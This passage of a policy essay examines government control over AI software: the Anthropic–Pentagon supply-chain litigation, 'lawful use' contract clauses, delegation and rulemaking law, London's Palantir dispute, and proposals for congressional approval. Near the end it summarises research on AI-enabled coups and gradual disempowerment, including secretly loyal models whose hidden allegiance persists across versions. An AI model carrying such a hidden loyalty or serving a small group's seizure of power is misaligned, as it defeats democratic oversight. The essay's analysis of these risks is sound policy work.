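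Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute, so she did not reach the free speech claim. She applied the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," so in her view it covers deceptive or subversive acts. Anthropic had told its customer openly what Claude would not do. At the hearing in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

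She was more concerned about future contractors. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a company that insists on a lawful restriction must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." National Law Review gives an example unrelated to AI ethics. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government a product, and so might count as a risk.

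The majority could answer that the statute still requires an agency head to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. The protection this gives depends on how closely judges check those findings, and the majority did not check Hegseth's very closely.

### Appeals since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing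 that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive, a small number for a forecast.

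For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's order against the wider restrictions also stands. An undated National Law Review article on the two rulings described her injunction as permanent and reported no known further action in that case.

### The case for government control

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only non-government brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor can endanger an operation without meaning to sabotage it. Voters can remove a president whose war they oppose, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic, and Amodei's successor may hold quite different views.

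Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives this argument some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A commander with ten minutes to respond to an attack can't spend them waiting for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But even occasional calls would matter if lives depended on the answer.

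This is a good reason not to depend on Claude but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, because the department could control its tools by buying different ones. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. The argument for compulsion would be stronger if every capable company refused the same work and the military had no substitute.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

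Amodei told the department that military decisions belonged to it, not private companies. He presented Anthropic's limits as advice from people who knew the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that makes boat engines may refuse to sell them for aircraft without claiming authority over the air force. By refusing publicly, Anthropic also informed voters about a clause they might otherwise never have heard of.

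Anthropic's technical expertise supports its position on weapons better than its position on surveillance. An engineer can measure how often Claude mistakes a bus for a tank. How much the state should know about its citizens is a political question, and building a model gives nobody special authority to answer it. Anthropic can still decline a sale without that authority, though it would need it to stop the government from doing the same work with another company's model, which Anthropic's contract could not do.

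### What "lawful use" allows

Company limits and military policy are both weak safeguards because a few people can change them without a vote. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and Hegseth changed the department's contracting policy with one memo. A statute would bind every vendor and every administration until Congress changed it, and a court could enforce it. But where Congress has not acted, a contract clause that requires only "lawful use" gives citizens no protection.

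In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Many apps also record where a phone goes, and data brokers sell those records. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that it bought such data and wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. The data covered phones in the United States, but staff needed special permission to search those records, which they had received five times in two and a half years. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have restricted such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

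Suppose an agency buys a month of records covering two million phones. It uses a model to find every phone that was at a protest on one Saturday and identify where each one spends the night. The model finds 4,000 phones and matches 3,600 to a home address. The agency now has a list of protesters' homes without having gone to a judge. Punishing those people for their views would violate the First Amendment, as the rulings about foreign students show, but buying and sorting the records may not violate any statute. The permission requirement that kept searches to five was the agency's own rule, and *Laird v. Tatum* would make it hard for a protester to sue merely because the list existed.

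Anthropic's restriction would probably have prohibited the protest search, but it would be hard to enforce because the company can't see what the department asks Claude to do. OpenAI's amended agreement expressly mentions purchased data but prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance. An official might argue that the search was meant to find one violent suspect and that including the other 3,999 phones was incidental.

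### The same clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases in March 2026. Its draft clause would have required AI vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose and barred those systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The agency published the clause for comment, so it was not binding.

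Such a clause could remove protections unrelated to war. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about essential government services without human review. Suppose a federal agency wants to use an OpenAI model to end people's benefits with no official involved, and no statute forbids it. This would violate the published policies, but the draft clause would allow it, and people who lost their benefits would have only their ordinary right to a hearing.

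A reasonable argument for the clause is that an agency with a legal duty to process claims shouldn't have to stop because a vendor has changed its terms. Congress could address that concern without leaving people worse off by writing the human review requirement into law before overriding the vendor's version of it.

### The people neither court heard from

Both lawsuits were between a company and the government. Civil liberties groups, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit, but none had a claim of their own. No court was deciding whether anyone had been watched unlawfully, and the people most likely to object to surveillance usually don't know it has happened.

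Their absence affected what the judges weighed. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases in wartime. That comparison left out the interests of people whose phones appear in a broker's database.

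Winning the rehearing would not help her much either. It could make Anthropic eligible for military contracts again, but the department could still insist on terms that allow "any lawful use" and buy from a company that accepts them.

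## Can voters and legislatures still change what the software does?

Congress could protect the people in a data broker's records by restricting searches of those records by every agency, whichever company's model the agency uses. But someone must then change the software to comply with the new statute, and if the software is proprietary, that may require the vendor's cooperation. American constitutional law sets one limit on this dependence by restricting private delegation, which means giving governmental power to a private body.

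### What officials may not hand over

In 1935 Congress let part of the coal industry regulate the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners agreed on maximum working hours, the agreement also bound the other companies in the scheme. Companies that stayed out paid a heavy tax. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." *A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017) quotes the passage in which Justice George Sutherland contrasted officials, whom he presumed to be disinterested, with private persons who may have interests of their own.

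A software vendor usually has less at stake than a rival coal producer, since it earns the same fee whether or not Harbor Remittance pays a fine. But some contracts tie the vendor's pay to the decision. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a US Medicare program that rewards vendors for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. If a vendor kept 10 percent of the savings, it would earn $2,000 by rejecting a $20,000 operation and nothing by approving it. A clinician must review the program's denials, but the vendor still has the kind of interest that worried Sutherland.

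The Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into it. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the fund's costs and the industry's revenue, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the percentage. An advocacy group argued that the FCC had handed its power to the nonprofit. The Court rejected this argument 6–3 because the FCC kept all decision-making authority and used the nonprofit only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC also appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget.

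The appeals court had ruled the other way, partly because nobody could document the FCC ever substantively changing the nonprofit's proposed figures. The Supreme Court considered it enough that the FCC kept the final power to decide, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* explains.

A dispute about horse racing shows what can happen when an agency lacks the power to change rules written by a private body. In 2020 Congress let a private body write safety rules for the sport. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve them if they were consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023.

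### Power that exists only on paper

Harbor's regulator would probably satisfy the test in *Consumers' Research*, because it may refuse to inspect any firm on the vendor's list and may eventually cancel the contract. But if it can't find out why Harbor scored 91, it can only accept or reject the score, not correct it. And if it removes Harbor from the list, it still won't know which of the 8,820 firms outside the list deserved a visit more. The FCC is in a stronger position because its staff can check an estimate of costs and revenue themselves.

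The regulator's power to cancel also depends on having an alternative. Michigan could pay to replace its unemployment system, but a regulator that has dismissed its analysts and has no money for a new system might keep using a bad score for years, even though no law requires it to.

A lawyer could compare this regulator with the trade commission before 2022, which could approve private rules but not change them. Congress had imposed the commission's limits by statute, however, while the regulator's limits come from a contract and a shortage of skills. Courts have mostly looked at an agency's legal powers, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether an agency loses its final say by buying software it cannot inspect. The doctrine is therefore more likely to stop Congress from openly giving a vendor the final say than to stop an agency from losing it through a series of purchases.

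Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that this kind of dependence weakens the case for having agencies at all. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agency staff have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that adopts results it can't explain uses neither ability. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that people deciding whether to accept a decision consider who had the right to make the rule as well as whether the decision is accurate. On this view, Harbor's owner could reasonably object to a secret formula even if it identified the right firms.

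### When a software update is a new rule

Federal agencies' duty to invite public comment on new rules does not cover internal procedures or computer repairs. A software update can be either a repair or a new rule, and courts drew some useful distinctions long before today's AI.

In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), a steel company asked the Environmental Protection Agency to stop treating its waste as hazardous. The agency refused, relying on a computer model of how pollutants spread through groundwater. A federal appeals court held that the model was a rule requiring public notice and comment, because the agency treated the model's results as binding and was not open to arguments against the model. By the same reasoning, a program that calculates Harbor's fine would need public comment if officials always adopted its figure and the program went beyond what the existing rule required.

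It is harder to demand public comment on a tool that only selects where officials look, such as a fraud score or a patrol map, because of *Department of Labor v. Kast Metals* (1984). In that case, a foundry objected to the formula that the government used to choose workplaces for safety inspections. Another appeals court held that the formula was a matter of procedure, since it determined where inspectors went but left employers' safety duties unchanged.

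Harbor might be able to use an exception. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a program in which the Labor Department offered employers with high injury rates a much lower chance of inspection if they took safety measures beyond what the law required. The court ruled that the department should have invited comments first, because the program pressured employers to change what they did. If money-transfer shops learned that they could avoid inspection only by turning away cash customers, the score would have a similar effect.

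*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a clearer test for AI, under which an update would require new public procedure when it amounts to amending the rule the system applies. Suppose Harbor's regulator receives two updates and runs both on last year's data for its 9,000 firms. The first update makes the program faster and selects the same 180 firms. The second gives more weight to cash and replaces 70 of the 180, mostly with small shops. The second update changes policy, so the regulator should have to defend it in public.

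The number of results an update changes matters less than whether it corrects a mistake in applying the rule or changes which facts count and how much. For example, an update that stopped the matching program from counting refunds as new transfers would change the fines of 150 firms, but it would bring the software back into line with a rule the public had already had a chance to discuss.

Public comment is also slow. Caputo notes that the government recently took three years to revise one number in an air pollution standard, and had to process 700,000 comments. No agency could do that for a model that its vendor updates every month. The Food and Drug Administration has partly solved this problem for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe its planned updates and how it will test them, and if the agency approves the plan, updates within it don't need a new application. A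 benefits agency could likewise take comments once on which updates its vendor may make without another round of comments. It would still need to be able to run the old and new versions on the same cases, which many contracts don't guarantee.

### London's refusal to buy from Palantir

Elected officials can sometimes stop a software purchase. London's Metropolitan Police planned to spend £50 million over two years on Palantir software to automate the analysis of intelligence in criminal investigations. The force needs approval from the office of the elected mayor, Sadiq Khan, to spend more than £500,000, and his deputy mayor for policing refused it on 21 May 2026.

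City Hall's stated reasons for scrapping the Met Police's deal with Palantir concerned procedure and money. Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026) reported that the Met had not submitted its procurement strategy for approval, which the mayor's policing office called a "clear and serious breach" of the rules. The office also objected that the Met had seriously considered only one supplier and had not shown value for money, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026).

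The Met's deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, disputed this in a public letter, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (2026). He wrote that a representative of the mayor's office had attended the March meeting that endorsed the plan, and that the Met had later answered 49 written questions. He said a search of suppliers on a government purchasing list had found only one that could meet the Met's needs. The contract would have run for one year with an option for a second, so the Met could look for alternatives as the market developed.

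By the Met's estimate, refusing the contract meant giving up £75.5 million in savings over two years, or about £25 million after the cost of the software. Jukes wrote that the Met would now have to cut about 500 jobs from the frontline instead of from its offices. These forecasts came from the organization that wanted the software, and the mayor's office had questioned whether the savings were achievable.

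The Met also kept using Palantir after the refusal. The force had already tested the company's software on its own staff records to find misconduct, and extended the test under its own spending authority. Jukes credited the software with identifying serious corruption, after several attempts to connect the records without Palantir had failed. In June the mayor's office let the Met keep this system for 12 months while the force looked for a long-term supplier, as Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reported. Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* put the cost at £2 million.

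Many of Palantir's opponents cared more about the company's work for the Israeli military and US immigration authorities than about procurement. Before the decision, Khan's spokesperson said Londoners wanted public money to go to companies that shared the city's values. Palantir sued in June, alleging its values were the real reason for the refusal.

The two sides settled on 14 October. According to CNA's *Palantir and London mayor's office settle lawsuit over UK police contract*, the mayor's policing office said in a joint statement that its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics" and that it had never had a policy against contracting with the company. Neither side admitted liability or paid damages. A new competition for the contract is under way, and the office must treat Palantir fairly but does not have to approve the company, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Palantir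 and Sadiq Khan drop legal battle over Met contract*. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir's 'values'* put the cost to taxpayers at up to £3.3 million.

An elected office therefore stopped a £50 million contract, which is more control than most cities have over police software. But it did so for reasons that Palantir or another supplier could fix with better paperwork. The settlement cancelled a trial due in January, so no judge decided whether a mayor may refuse a company because voters object to its conduct. Nobody had decided whether the police should use AI to analyze intelligence at all, and the mayor's office left that question open when it agreed to a new competition.

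### Surveillance ordinances

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed ordinances that usually require a council vote before the police acquire surveillance technology. The police must also publish a policy for using it and report on it each year. Unlike a procurement rule, such an ordinance lets councillors ask whether the city should have the technology at all.

A city can adopt a private system without its council's approval, as New Orleans did. In 2018 The Verge reported that the city's police had used Palantir's software since 2012 to identify people likely to be involved in violence. Palantir had supplied it free of charge, so the council had no purchase to approve, and key council members had not known about it. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks of the report.

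In December 2020 the New Orleans city council banned predictive policing software and face recognition. It loosened the ban in 2022, allowing the police to use face recognition to look for particular suspects in serious crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones from a network of cameras that a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran with its own face-matching software. The police had not bought or operated the system. The police chief paused the alerts that April, while the newspaper was investigating.

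In both cases journalists found the system, and the city soon stopped or paused its use. An ordinance would work better if it covered every technology the police use, including gifts and systems owned by others.

Voters may also prefer fewer restrictions. In March 2024 San Franciscans approved a measure that lets the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before asking the city's legislators to approve a policy. By then officers may rely on the technology, which makes it harder to refuse, as happened in London with Palantir's test on staff records. Still, San Francisco's police got this freedom through a public vote rather than a contract that few people had read.

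### Public registers

Voters can't campaign against a system they have never heard of. Several governments have therefore created public registers of the algorithms they use, but agencies have been slow to fill them in. The Netherlands opened a national register in 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems at 70 central government organizations, and only 5 percent of the systems were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory for most of them.

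Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

The US federal inventory is much larger. Caputo cites 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies had designated as high-impact. But agencies largely apply that label themselves, which is how ELITE, the deportation-mapping app, went without it. Readers can also learn from an entry that a system exists, but not how often it is wrong. Registers would be more useful if agencies had to publish error rates and could not spend money on unregistered systems.

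### Rights to audit and leave

A legislature that orders a change to the software needs an agency that can carry it out. The agency can prepare by securing the contractual right to test the software on its own cases, keep old versions, receive notice of updates, and export its data in a format another company can use. It also needs staff who can use these rights and enough time to build or buy a replacement.

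Britain's National Health Service (NHS) shows why timing matters. Palantir runs its main data platform under a £330 million contract. The government could have ended the contract in 2027, and two parliamentary committees had called for it to do so. In November 2026 the health minister, James Frith, instead kept Palantir until March 2029, calling the extension "a bridge, not the final destination." According to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*, he plans to begin choosing a replacement in the second half of 2027, which should take 18 months. A process that started in July would finish around the end of 2028, leaving three months to move the hospitals' data, while one that started in October would finish after Palantir's contract had ended.

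Campaigners thought an earlier exit was possible. In the blog post *One end date is not an exit*, europeanpowell notes that the legal group Foxglove says the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. The post also reports that the housing ministry replaced Palantir and says it saved millions, and that five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial. By contrast, Britain's electricity grid operator reportedly said it could not hold a competition because its critical processes relied too heavily on Palantir. These cases suggest that leaving is easier when a system does one limited job, though an NHS platform and a police trial differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

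### Asking Congress first

Most of these methods can delay or prevent a purchase, but they rarely specify what the software may do afterward. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous systems one by one. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases," which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops inside the country. Agencies could develop and test AI for these purposes, but would need Congress's approval to deploy it.

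To get permission, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards and its test results. Congress could then pass an ordinary law authorizing that system and specifying who may use it, what they may use it for, and which updates need a new vote. Officials who deliberately deployed an unapproved system, and vendors who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would also get its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties.

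The proposal would mainly change who needs the votes. To ban a system today over a president's veto, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or up to 290 representatives and 67 senators. Under the proposal, a majority in either chamber could stop a new system by voting against it. Congress can't get the same result by approving AI in general and letting one chamber cancel particular uses later, because the Supreme Court ruled out such one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

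Useful systems might wait years for approval because Congress already struggles to pass laws. The Institute for Law & AI considers this concern reasonable, but thinks it would be worse to let the executive branch automate itself without closer supervision. A Congress loyal to the president might also approve whatever he asks for.

The proposal also leaves a gap, because it would approve "narrow" AI systems in advance on the grounds that they are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. ELITE mostly maps and filters records, so it might well count as narrow. The proposal is therefore better suited to a future system that finds suspects, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions than to the software immigration officers already carry.

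### Why some researchers expect voters to lose influence

The proposal rests on a broader argument about why governments obey the public. Its first premise is that leaders need officials to carry out their orders, and officials can refuse. In 1972 President Richard Nixon's White House gave IRS head Johnnie Walters a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. The Institute for Law & AI points out that officials have consciences and careers to protect, and can go to prison for breaking the law.

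The second premise is that governments also need ordinary people's work. Workers pay taxes, staff hospitals and can go on strike, so a government that ignores them entirely will eventually suffer for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, centers on this premise. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation, and may drift away from those interests as that dependence weakens.

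AI could replace much of the human work that governments depend on. When a president needs 100 tax examiners to audit critics, any of them can refuse or call a journalist. If software selected the returns, wrote the letters and calculated the penalties, a handful of engineers might be enough. Governments that get most of their revenue from highly automated companies would also have less to fear from strikes.

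The last premise is that the software would obey whoever controls it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders might openly deploy systems loyal to them personally, somebody might build in a secret loyalty that persists in later versions, or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

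If all four premises are true, people could keep the right to vote but lose much of what makes a government respect election results. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen unintentionally, as each agency and company automates for its own good reasons, while Davidson and colleagues are concerned with people who would bring it about deliberately.

The first premise has reasonable historical support, but Robodebt showed that human officials are not a reliable safeguard. Governments can also weaken officials' independence without AI. Caputo describes a 2026 US rule that makes it easier to dismiss some career officials who work on policy.

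The second premise is less secure. Retired people do little paid work, yet voting gives them considerable political influence. Researchers have tested a similar idea on countries that fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. Some found that oil makes a country less democratic, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found no such effect when they followed countries over long periods. A supporter could reply that retired voters still rely on working officials to count their ballots and enforce the result.

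### The case that AI could strengthen public control

Caputo is more hopeful. As governments took on more technical problems, from railroad rates to air pollution, they had to employ experts whose work judges and legislators could not easily follow. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one such case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." AI might help by reading a large record, explaining it in plain language and finding the assumptions behind a decision. A legislator with three assistants could then question an agency with thousands of experts.

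Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system involved in a decision, documenting its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its software against set standards. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so oversight would cost less per case as the agency grew. Caputo also speculates that better methods for examining AI might eventually let outsiders check whether a decision was correct, not just whether the agency followed the proper steps.

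Schneier reports that 20 percent of state legislative staff in the United States said they used AI by the end of 2024, and another 40 percent were considering it. He thinks AI strengthens whoever uses it, so its effect depends on whether legislators use it to do their own work or to adopt what party leaders and lobbyists give them.

Software can also carry out a democratic decision faster than a bureaucracy. With a well-designed system, officials could correct a faulty rule, like the one that denied Medicaid to Colorado women with cancer, for everyone in a day. But a president could just as quickly give an improper order to investigate his critics, and the software would carry it out even where an official might have refused.

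One possible answer is to build systems that refuse illegal orders. The Institute for Law & AI brought more than 40 scholars together in August 2025 to discuss such designs. In its proposal, the institute acknowledges that a system that refuses only illegal orders will still carry out harmful ones that no law forbids.

### Evidence that would help decide

The hopeful view depends on AI tools helping outsiders find faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers could test this by putting known errors into copies of real agency files and asking two groups of legislative staff to find them, one with AI tools and one without. Getting agencies and vendors to give legislators the real files would be harder. An AI assistant can't find an assumption that the files omit, and most vendors who completed the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets gave no performance results.

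On the pessimistic view, officials will refuse less often as agencies automate. Counting refusals would be misleading, because better software also gives officials fewer reasons to refuse. Agencies could instead test this by adding a few plainly unlawful recommendations to the cases officials review, while making sure none takes effect. If officials rejected 90 out of 100 of these recommendations this year and 40 out of 100 in five years, the check Walters provided would be disappearing.

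Governments could also record how long it takes to update the software after a new law or court ruling, and whether it takes longer when a vendor controls the software. A shorter delay would support the claim that AI makes agencies easier to direct, but only if unlawful instructions were not just as easy to implement.

Kulveit and colleagues' claim about work will take longer to test. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes. If automation greatly reduced the share from these taxes in some countries and their governments remained as responsive to voters as before, the claim would be much weaker.
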